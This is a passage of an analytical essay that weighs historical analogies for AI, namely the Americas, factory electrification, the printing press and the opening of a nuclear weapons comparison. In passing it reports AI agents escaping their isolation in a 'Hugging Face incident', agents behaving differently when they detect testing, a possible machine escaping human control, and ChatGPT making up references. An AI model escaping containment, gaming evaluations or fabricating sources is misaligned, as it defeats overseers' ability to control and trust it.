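Douthat notes that the full importance of the discovery of the Americas took decades or even centuries to become clear, so Europeans had plenty of time to revise their ideas. He expects AI to move much faster.

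### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Forecasters often list the possible outcomes and rule out the ones that seem unlikely. This fails if the true outcome was never on the list. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls such missing possibilities *unconceived alternatives*, and he thinks science has always had this problem.

He bases this on the history of science, as he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Physicists replaced Aristotle's mechanics with Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. In each case, he argues, the evidence people had when they believed the old theory also strongly supported the later one, which nobody had thought of yet. He infers that today's theories probably also have equally good alternatives that nobody has thought of. John Stuart Mill had already suggested a reason in the nineteenth century, which is that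 there may be a thousand possible hypotheses that, "for want of anything analogous in our experience, our minds are unfitted to conceive".

Most philosophers of science do not give up a theory just because it might have an unknown rival. Philip Kitcher's answer, written before Kyle Stanford's work, was "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". This is sensible advice for scientists, who can switch theories when a better one appears, but worse advice for someone preparing for a disaster, who may need to have thought of the disaster before it happens.

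Kyle Stanford's argument is about theories, but in *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues find a similar problem with harms from AI. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is. With the most advanced AI, they can't even list everything that might go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

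Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into ones that have happened, ones that people have only imagined and ones that nobody has imagined. Writing detailed scenarios can move a catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one. For example, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write similar scenarios for AI, and insurance underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each one is. This would add to the catastrophes people have imagined, but nobody could tell how many remained unimagined.

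All three readings of the Americas left out major consequences. Even the one that turned out to be right, as Douthat describes it, was about exploration, settlement, conquest and the fate of empires. It didn't include the epidemics that would kill a large share of the people already living there, or the maize and potatoes that would feed much of the rest of the world.

It would also be a mistake, as Douthat himself warns, to favour the middle view of AI just because the middle view of the Americas was right. The middle view depends on which other views people have thought of, so adding a more extreme one can change it.

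### An event that happens only once

Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether they were right. Over many forecasts, they can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when they predicted a 70% chance of rain. A forecast that AI has a 70% chance of transforming the world by a certain date will have only one result, and a single result is compatible with almost any probability.

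Popper thought that we can also learn little about events of this kind in advance. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he argued that observing one unique process can't help us foresee its future. However carefully we watch a single caterpillar, we won't learn that it will turn into a butterfly.

This is too pessimistic, because someone who knew enough biology might find the beginnings of wings inside the caterpillar. We can also learn from smaller events along the way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021, in which professional forecasters predicted AI's progress on two difficult benchmarks. Progress was significantly faster than they expected, and AI experts had underestimated it by even more. Both groups could then adjust their next forecasts. Vinge also made a prediction that people could check, writing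 in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

But a forecaster could be well calibrated about benchmarks and still be hopeless at predicting what AI will do to society, because benchmark results and social effects have different causes.

The number of chances to learn also depends on how the change happens. Europeans discovered the Americas only once, but they made thousands of later voyages, and each returning ship was a chance to check earlier reports. New AI models could provide similar chances to learn if each one is only somewhat more capable than the last. There would be fewer chances if capabilities jumped suddenly, and perhaps none if the first ultraintelligent machine escaped human control.

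### Concepts from a world of human inventors

Even a correct prediction might be hard to express, because many ordinary words imply that people do the thinking. A *tool*, for example, is something a person uses for their own purposes. Vinge argued that a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. This is not obviously right, since people might build an intelligent machine to serve them, and rabbits did not build us. But anyone who calls the machine a tool takes for granted that people will control it, an assumption that a forecaster ought to examine.

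The word *job* has a similar problem, because asking what new jobs AI will create assumes that employers will still need people for some work. When a machine takes over a task, we expect the worker to move to another one, as many bank tellers did after cash machines arrived. Qureshi asks us to imagine a cash machine that could also manage the bank's IT systems, contribute to its strategy and give customers financial advice, all more cheaply than people could. It would then be unclear why the bank should employ anyone.

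*Economic growth* would still be measurable, but it might no longer show that most people were getting richer. In the past it usually did make most people richer, partly because businesses needed workers and had to pay them. If machines did all the work, output could grow enormously while people without property or government support had no income. Labour productivity, which is output divided by hours worked, would be even less informative. If output stayed the same while people worked a tenth as many hours, productivity would rise tenfold, though there would be no more to consume.

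Even the concept of discovery might need rethinking. *Quo Vadis?* warns that human cognitive limits could make it hard to assess the knowledge that machines produce. If a machine had a working theory that no person could understand, it would be unclear whether science had explained anything.

Old concepts can still be useful. Columbus thought he had reached Asia, so Europeans called the Caribbean islands "the Indies" and their inhabitants "Indians". Those names were wrong, but a report that the islands had people, farms and gold was still informative. Similarly, we can ask whether people will have enough to eat, whether they will be safe and who will be able to overrule whom. These questions make sense whether humans or AIs do the inventing, so for a world with superhuman AI they are probably better questions than what the unemployment rate will be.

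### Which difficulties are peculiar to a last invention?

Someone in 1900 who tried to describe the year 2000 would have faced several of these difficulties. They could not have known what scientists would discover, they would have overlooked important possibilities, and the twentieth century was going to happen only once. AI taking over inventing, as in the last-invention claim, would make these difficulties worse only if it also sped up change or removed the chance to correct mistakes.

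The other difficulties are more specific to the claim. The history of human invention stops being a good guide when something else can invent, we would be trying to predict something more intelligent than ourselves, and words like "job" might no longer fit. Douthat's European faced only milder versions of these difficulties, because the explorers were human and nothing they found in the Americas, however strange, replaced them as explorers.

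These difficulties affect some questions about AI more than others. Suppose an AI system, with no human help, invents a better scanner for detecting cancer. Hospitals would still have to find the money for it, install it and persuade patients to use it. The history of earlier scanners might be a good guide to how long that would take, even though people invented all of them.

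## Is AI like electricity?

The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularised calling AI "the new electricity", meaning that it will transform almost every industry. Economists who study general-purpose technologies, the kind that spread across most of the economy, draw a different lesson from electricity, that the benefits can arrive decades late. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology, accept both lessons. They add that the usual policy tools can handle AI, largely because people will have decades to adjust.

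Someone could accept Ng's conclusion that AI will transform every industry without accepting the other conclusions drawn from the analogy with electricity. If AI transformed every industry within five years, Ng would be right, but the usual policy tools would probably be too slow.

### How American factories switched to electricity

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station, the first commercial central power station in the United States, began supplying customers in New York on September 4, 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, reports that only 3% of homes used electric lighting at the turn of the century. By 1940, 78.7% of occupied homes had electric lighting.

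The comparison with AI usually concerns factories. This is mostly due to the economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" made them the standard example of a slow payoff. (A dynamo is an electric generator.)

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The shafts turned all day, even when most machines were idle, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

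Factories moved away from this system in overlapping steps:

1. From the 1880s, some owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. From the 1890s, others used several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. They could then stop one group without stopping the rest.
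3. Finally, owners gave each machine its own motor and took down the shafts. Machines could now stand in the order in which the work passed between them, and cranes could move overhead.

The last step mattered most because it allowed a better factory layout, which brought much larger gains than the energy savings. Switching to group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so this saved less than 1% of total costs. In 1901, an engineering professor reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric driving even if it had used several times as much power.

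The remaining figures in the table below come from two later studies, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for factory machinery | Factory output per hour of work (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 |
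| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 12 to 15% in each of the first three decades, then by 72% in the 1920s. David and Wright found a similar break in total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. It had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the cause was probably something they had in common rather than an invention in one or two of them.

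Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Their old plants still worked, and it did not pay to scrap them. Electricity from the utilities did not become much cheaper until about 1914 to 1917. In the 1920s, firms were investing heavily and could build new plants around electric motors. Some never changed over completely, and one shoe factory in Maine was still using line shafts in 1962.

The forty years that electricity took depended on the labour market and an investment boom as well as on the technology. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers more reason to reorganise work.

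### What David thought the history could show

David originally used electricity to explain the disappointing effect of computers on productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David replied that it was too early to be disappointed. He estimated that computers were about as widespread in the American economy in the late 1980s as electric motors had been in factories at the start of the twentieth century.

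He also pointed out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it is more than halfway to full adoption. Suppose its share of production follows a symmetrical S-curve, growing fastest at 50%. Average costs fall fastest, in dollars, at that point. But costs keep falling, so a similar saving soon afterwards is a slightly larger percentage of what remains, and the percentage fall peaks a little past halfway.

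David thought the history of electricity could show that a long delay was no proof of failure, but not whether or when computers would cause a surge in productivity, because that depended on decisions people had not yet made. He also warned that similar statistics might be a coincidence and not a sign of the same underlying causes.

Even electricity did not always take forty years. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a country that adopts a technology later can avoid many of the pioneers' mistakes. Much of the American delay came from working out how to use electric motors, which later adopters did not have to repeat. AI could spread in the same way, slowly among the first firms to reorganise around it and much faster among those that copy them.

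Other technologies also paid off late. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, as the IMF (2025) recounts. One reason was that the industries using steam were at first a small part of the economy. AI could have the same problem if it made programmers far more productive but did little for nurses and builders. Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison but wants to give other episodes equal weight. American productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers eventually produced was disappointingly brief.

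Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the same history to war in *Engines of Power*. They argue that electricity changed military power broadly but slowly, largely by making the civilian economy more productive. They expect AI to do the same, which would favour countries with a strong AI industry over those that only acquire a few AI weapons.

### What "normal technology" means

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they predict that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. They offer this prediction as the median outcome and do not give probabilities.

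"AI as Normal Technology" expects AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025, so "normal" does not mean that progress will stop at some familiar level. The paper declines to say what would come after those advances. It argues that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

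The prediction depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns them into products people can use. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the last stage, *diffusion*, into early adoption by individuals and slower adaptation by organisations, laws and institutions. For electricity, invention included discovering the principles of electromagnetism, innovation produced appliances, and adaptation included redesigning factories. For software, the stages are better models, coding agents (programs that write and test code by themselves), programmers learning to use the agents well, and a restructured software industry.

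In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that this last stage takes decades and had barely begun even in software. He speculated that companies might eventually stop buying most of their software and have AI write it to order. He also compared AI agents sold as "drop-in replacements" for workers to the electric motors that factory owners at first swapped in for their steam engines.

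There are several reasons to expect adaptation to be slow:

- Learning to use AI well takes practice, and developers need to see how a product fails in real use before they can improve it.
- Some changes require many people to act together. American air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, although everyone can see what this costs.
- Earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that is easy to speed up. What remains is often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints.
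- In competitive fields, everyone's gains can cancel out. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write longer filings, neither is better off.

The last three come from Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). None of them depends on how intelligent AI is, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone won't remove the delay. But the delay won't necessarily last for decades, since institutions sometimes change quickly when they have to, as many offices did when Covid-19 sent their staff home.

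### The critics

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

A more serious objection concerns AI that does AI research. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which such AI improves itself and soon far surpasses people. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed recursive self-improvement. They answered that it would not lead to superintelligence, because some obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the AI and cannot be removed by improving its technical design.

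Alexander also disputes their view of human limits, a part of the disagreement that can at least be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than teams of trained people using simple software. Alexander replied that evolution in the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor object that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology. They think elections are so unpredictable that well-equipped people already achieve most of the possible accuracy.

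The political scientist Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan in 2026, agrees with him that the changes will take longer than Silicon Valley expects. But he asks why new companies could not organise themselves around AI from the start and need far less human judgement. The history of electricity offers some support for this idea, since many of the gains of the 1920s came from new plants. It also shows that new plants can take a long time to replace old ones.

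### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The two groups disagreed mostly about whether and when someone will build "strong AGI", which the article defines roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

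All five agreed that AI would be a normal technology until then. When AI took over one task, people would move to another, and the remaining human tasks would limit the overall speed-up. They also agreed that things would "not be normal at all" if strong AGI arrived and came into use within a decade. Such AI would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so workers could no longer rely on switching tasks to stay employed.

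Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this to happen. They think nobody can build strong AGI purely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since shortened its forecasts sharply. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

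Some of what the five agreed on already looks out of date. They wrote that AI would not be able to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI, and that even in early 2029 it would not independently discover new science. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had arguably done both by building a prototype operating system and solving two physics problems. This could mean that strong AGI is closer than they thought, or that AI can be quite autonomous while its economic effects remain normal. In the second case, autonomy was the wrong thing to watch.

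### An exception for self-improvement

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The year before, he and Kapoor had called AI researchers "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, though they admitted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. Narayanan still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

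The exception makes the framework easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. Many people want to know whether AI will stop behaving like earlier technologies, and predicting that it will behave like them unless something changes leaves that question open. The exception is also a real possibility, since AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision.

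It is also hard to reconcile with the original essay, which said that the argument for slow economic change would hold however fast AI methods improved. The two statements can both be true if self-improvement speeds up economic change only when it makes AI better at more than invention. If AI became better only at designing AI, hospitals and courts would still adapt at their usual pace. They would adapt faster if AI also became good enough to design the products, persuade the customers and run the reorganised firm.

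### How fast is AI spreading?

The best-known evidence that AI is spreading at record speed is a chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the chart compares ChatGPT with services like Facebook, which became useful only once other people had joined, and Spotify, which at first required an invitation. They also object that the chart stops after two months. About a year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users.

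Their main point is that deployment, which makes a model available, differs from diffusion, which depends on people using it. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but how many use it, how often and for what are separate questions. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

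Those figures and the 2024 estimate of how much of Americans' working time involved generative AI are now old, and AI has improved greatly since. In slides for a talk, Narayanan gives the labour productivity gain corresponding to the 2024 estimate as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This implies that people were about 25% more productive while using AI, which is a large gain for them even though the effect on the whole economy was small.

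Programming is the better test, because AI has gone further there than in almost any other occupation. At Anthropic, AI went from writing very little of the approved code to writing most of it in under a year and a half. Electric motors took about thirty years to make a similar rise in American factories. The comparison favors AI, since Anthropic is a single company that makes the technology and employs experts in using it, but the difference is still very large.

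However, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Narayanan offers an explanation that fits these results. He divides most intellectual work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. In software, each is roughly a third of the work. AI has shortened the second part, but the other two have grown to fill some of the time saved. If doing the work took no time and the other parts stayed the same, a programmer could finish only 50% more projects. He adds that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, although AI now writes most of the code.

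This looks a lot like a factory with a new motor but its old shafts. Yet the results also give some support to people who expect faster change. A 30% rise in releases within a few years is large compared with the 14% or so that a factory owner in 1899 could expect output per hour to rise over the next decade. And the 50% limit applies only while people do all the deciding and delivering.

AI adoption may also feel faster than it is. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet, waited for computers to get cheaper and learned to use it gradually. A new AI capability is available to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling of speed as a cognitive bias, but they now think this difference explains much of that feeling.

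### Where the comparison fails

Once engineers had settled on common standards, a unit of electricity from one power station did the same work as a unit from another, and they could calculate what a motor would do before they installed it. AI is much less predictable. Kapoor and colleagues all thought that in 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. This is a reason to expect AI to spread more slowly than electricity, at least where mistakes are expensive, because firms have to check its work.

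Electricity also has no goals. It can kill people, but it doesn't look for ways around its insulation, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way out of their isolation in the Hugging Face incident. This difference weakens the inference that because society learned to live safely with electricity, it can do the same with AI, though it has little bearing on how soon AI will raise productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor treat safety as a separate argument and think that controlling AI does not require giving it the right goals. But they also joined the team behind *AI 2027* in recommending that people treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

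The most important difference for timing is that AI could do the research that improves AI. Engineers had to design each improvement in electrical technology, and better motors did not increase the number of engineers. If AI does its own research, progress could accelerate for as long as the returns to research stay high enough.

A dynamo also could not redesign a factory. The forty-year delay occurred because people had to realise that the shafts were unnecessary, work out a better layout, train workers and find the money to build. AI can already help with some of this by studying how an office works, suggesting a different arrangement and writing the software to connect the parts. Changing an office's software is also usually cheaper than putting up a new building. Under Bartha's test for analogies, this difference may be a critical disanalogy, because AI could let organisations restructure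 without a long delay.

How much of the link AI breaks probably depends on the kind of reorganisation a firm needs. An insurance company could let AI redesign its claims department in a month, if the AI were good enough and the managers agreed. But it might still need a regulator's permission to let the AI reject claims, and it would have to wait for the first court cases to find out who was liable when the AI got one wrong.

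## Is AI like the printing press?

People who compare AI to the printing press are usually more interested in religion, science and politics than those who compare it to electricity, who mostly want to know when it will raise productivity. They argue that printing made knowledge easier to copy, which changed religion, science and politics in ways that the early printers didn't foresee. AI also makes knowledge easier to produce and spread, so its most important effects may be ones that its developers don't intend.

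The comparison is older than today's AI. Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, applied it to computer networks in a paper for the research organisation RAND. He drew four lessons:

- The changes would be as dramatic as those that followed printing in Europe.
- Unintended consequences would matter more than intended ones.
- The full effects would take decades to appear.
- Governments should leave the internet unregulated and take a more experimental approach to policy.

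Dewar called this "speculation of the highest order". He thought each further parallel between printing and networks made similar effects more likely, but a parallel is good evidence only if it involves whatever caused printing's effects. He did propose a cause. Printing was the first true way for one person to reach many, and networks were the first way for many people to reach many others. Both changed how people preserve, find and correct knowledge.

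In February 2023, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the MIT dean Daniel Huttenlocher published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that generative AI was about to shake up human thinking more than anything had since the invention of printing. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) calls AI the biggest thing since Gutenberg's press. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, counts 19 current technologies that deserve the comparison, including AI, gene editing and robotics.

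### Fifty years of printing

Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that by 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. The British Library's catalogue of early printing lists almost 28,000 editions. The number of copies is less certain, but Daily Maverick gives a round figure of 20 million, for a continent of about 70 million people. Dewar reports that printers made as many books in those fifty years as scribes had in the previous thousand.

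Printing might have spread even faster if its key technique had not been a trade secret. Metal type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and the first known manual on making it appeared only in 1540. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Forty of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500.

### Did printing make cities richer?

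Economists had found no sign of printing's effect in figures for national productivity or income, so Dittmar looked at individual cities. Most of them have no income figures, so he used population instead. More people died in these cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who usually came for work and higher wages. Between 1500 and 1600, cities that had a press by 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more than similar cities without one.

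Printers may have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway, but the printing cities had not grown significantly faster than the others in the previous century. Dittmar also estimated the effect of printing using each city's distance from Mainz. The technique for making metal type was secret, and nearly all the early printers were Germans, most of whom had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press early, whatever its prospects. If cities near Mainz began to grow faster only after Gutenberg, printing is a plausible reason. This method gave a much larger effect, of 78 percentage points. When Dittmar used the distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead, he found no significant effect.

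Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts that distance from Mainz mattered much. More than 120 cities already had presses by 1480, so a town that wanted one in the 1490s did not need to be near Mainz. Zhao also ran simulations in which distance from one random place completely determined an outcome. Distance from a second, irrelevant place was still statistically significant more than 90% of the time. Dittmar's test with five other cities partly answers this objection, but five is a small sample.

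Some evidence also suggests that the towns with early presses were unusual. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2019), in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, found that towns with early public clocks were more likely to get early presses, and they suggest that these towns had more people with technical skills. Such people might have helped a town grow even without a press.

The 20-point gap is therefore better established than its cause, and the 78-point estimate deserves less confidence. Most of the gap came from ports. In other cities it was only about 10 points and could easily have been due to chance. Dittmar explains this by arguing that printing spread skills that were especially useful to merchants. The first known printed mathematics textbook, published in Treviso in 1478, was for young men going into trade, and hundreds of similar books followed. If he is right, printing helped most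 in places where people could already profit from what the books taught.

### Eisenstein and Johns

City growth is poor evidence of printing's effects on religion or science. For those effects, Dewar relied on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing was an important cause of the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution, and that it made the Renaissance last.

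Eisenstein's main idea was "typographical fixity". A scribe who copied a book by hand repeated the old mistakes and usually added new ones, so texts got worse over time. A printer made hundreds of identical copies, so readers in different cities could find the same mistake on the same page and report it. The printer could then correct it in the next edition, and texts began to improve. Printed texts were also much harder to lose. Eisenstein thought the Italian revival of classical learning lasted, when earlier ones had faded, because printers had made so many copies. Astronomers could compare ancient authorities and notice that they disagreed, as Copernicus did before publishing his own theory in 1543. In a passage that A Working Library quotes, she calls fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning".

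Adrian Johns, another historian, objects that early printed books were not fixed at all. In *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, a short companion to his 1998 book *The Nature of the Book*, he explains that early printers did not feel bound to follow an author's text exactly. Piracy was widespread. By around 1525, unauthorised printers were producing Martin Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers. Official editions could also contain serious errors. In 1631 the English king's Bible printer left the "not" out of the seventh commandment, which then read "Thou shalt commit adultery".

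According to Johns, people learned to trust books because of the practices and laws that developed around the press. Printing houses had reputations to protect, governments licensed books, and copyright law later made it possible to tell an authorised edition from a pirated one.

Stallybrass, who also studies early books, reports that most scholars in the field believe Johns has finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis. But Johns's and Eisenstein's accounts overlap. Kirkus Reviews notes that Johns accepts that printing stabilised texts to some degree. A reader who spots an error in a pirated book can still warn everyone who owns the same edition. Johns's objection is strongest against the idea that the press produced these effects by itself.

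Kissinger and his co-authors wrote in The Wall Street Journal that an unprecedented "consolidation and spread of information generated the scientific method". New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) objects to this sort of history and calls the press a bad analogy for AI. The dates are a reason for caution, since the Enlightenment began more than two centuries after Gutenberg, which left plenty of time for other causes.

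### What carries over to AI

Printing had effects that its users did not expect. The Catholic Church printed a great deal, but as different versions of the Bible multiplied, people began to doubt that there was a single infallible text. Clark, in *Introduction*, suggests that printed books succeeded immediately because they looked just like the old ones and nobody could yet see how much printing would change. AI's developers, by contrast, constantly predict that it will transform the world. But someone can expect an upheaval without knowing which institutions it will damage, so the comparison with printing's unexpected effects still seems sound.

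Both technologies also affect whom people believe. Printing let Luther reach ordinary Germans without the Church's approval, and chatbots let people get medical or legal advice without asking a professional. But AI could also concentrate authority. Printing increased the number of authors a reader could consult, whereas an AI model condenses what many authors wrote into one answer. Kissinger and colleagues expected a few organisations to control the most powerful models. If most people put their questions to the same few models, the companies that train them could end up with more influence over belief than any printer had.

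Finally, the gains came with serious harms. Printing spread disinformation and state propaganda and helped inflame Europe's wars of religion, as Iskander Rehman recounts in Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*. These wars may have cancelled some of the economic benefit. In Dittmar's simplest comparison, the printing cities led by 20 percentage points between 1500 and 1600 but by only 7 between 1500 and 1800. The output of German presses fell by about 80% during the Thirty Years War, which began in 1618.

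### A press cannot write

A printing press copies what a person has written, while AI can write something new. Rehman mentions this difference but thinks critics who dwell on such differences miss the point, because historical analogies should raise questions, not supply ready-made answers. That is a good defence, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the analogy to predict what AI will do, as Dewar wanted to do for networks.

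The difference matters more for some predictions than for others. It hardly weakens the prediction that AI will spread disinformation, since a machine that writes propaganda is at least as useful to a propagandist as one that copies it. It matters far more for predictions about science. Printing gave Copernicus the books he needed, but he still had to do the astronomy. The press could not improve itself either, and printing technology barely changed between 1500 and 1800. Unlike a printing press, an AI system can answer a question that no book has answered, carry out a task by itself or help to design its successor.

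Kissinger and colleagues saw a further difference in how people come to trust what they learn. They argued that Enlightenment science advanced in steps that others could test and teach, but AI produces results without showing how it reached them. It might therefore increase human knowledge without increasing understanding. When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's views about technology, it made up nearly all of them.

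Their contrast is a little too sharp, because people can often test a result without knowing where it came from. A biologist can check a predicted protein structure in the laboratory, whether the prediction came from a colleague or a machine. Advice about how to negotiate with Russia is much harder to check. There, people normally rely on the adviser's reasons and track record, so an unexplained answer is a problem.

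### Slow to start, then very fast

Eisenstein thought that a full century passed before the outlines of new world pictures began to emerge. In the meantime, printers spread old errors as readily as new truths. Dewar concluded that networks would take decades, because he thought things happen faster now but deep cultural change is still slow. We cannot work out how much faster from the history of printing, so "decades" is his own guess.

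Sidley thinks the difference in speed is one of the main reasons to worry. He argues that institutions had decades or centuries to adapt to printing and will not have that long to adapt to AI. This may be true, but it makes the earlier adjustment sound more successful than it was. Europeans were still fighting wars of religion almost two hundred years after Gutenberg.

Printing did bring change quickly in some respects. The historian Ada Palmer (2023) describes a series of steps from the bulky Bibles of 1450 to slim pocket books forty years later, and then to networks of news riders and pamphleteers twenty years after that. Those networks already existed when Luther published his Ninety-Five Theses in October 1517. By the end of the year, printers in five cities as far apart as Wittenberg and Basel had published his writings, and the theses reached Rome by January, as Zhao recounts. Printers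 went on to produce around ten million copies of pamphlets by 1530. When the same Luther pamphlet appeared in cities both near Wittenberg and more than 400 kilometres away, the distant printings came only about a month later on average.

AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. In this respect it is more like Luther's pamphlets than Gutenberg's Bibles. A new belief or a new kind of fraud could spread before anyone has worked out how to respond, though firms and governments won't necessarily reorganise around AI quickly.

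### Would institutions make AI trustworthy?

If Johns is right, early printing wasn't trustworthy by nature, and it is a mistake to ask whether AI is. AI might become reliable enough for most purposes once there are good independent tests, clear rules about who is liable for mistakes, and companies that lose customers when their models make things up. Kissinger and colleagues similarly wanted the people who govern AI to be accountable, and thought strong cultural norms would do more than legal enforcement to stop people from relying on it too much.

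This reply is persuasive for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but less so for AI that acts. A licensing office could read a book before anyone sold it, and the book would not change afterwards. An AI agent may meet situations that no tester tried, and it may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Institutions would still help, but copying the ones that worked for books would not be enough.

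Historians' disagreements also lead to different advice about regulation. Dewar wanted governments to leave the internet alone because, he claimed, societies that regulated printing suffered for it. The historical record only partly supports him. In the first fifty years, printers faced few rules and their trade spread quickly. But Johns points out that for two and a half centuries printers supported government regulation because it gave them a stable market. Licensing was still in force in England when a London printer produced Isaac Newton's *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* in 1687. In 1695, England became the first country to abolish licensing, and the uproar that followed led to copyright.

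Whether AI resembles printing also depends on which historian one follows. On Eisenstein's account, printing helped science because readers in different cities had the same words in front of them. A chatbot may give two people different answers to the same question, or change its answer when one of them rephrases it, so AI would not automatically bring the same benefit. On Johns's account, a reader in 1525 couldn't be sure of having the same words as anyone else either. AI would then look quite a lot like early printing, before copyright existed.

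## Is AI like nuclear weapons?

Governments have controlled nuclear weapons from the start, so people who want governments to control AI often use nuclear weapons as a model. Some have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Others want a government programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or a balance of threats like the one between the Cold War superpowers.

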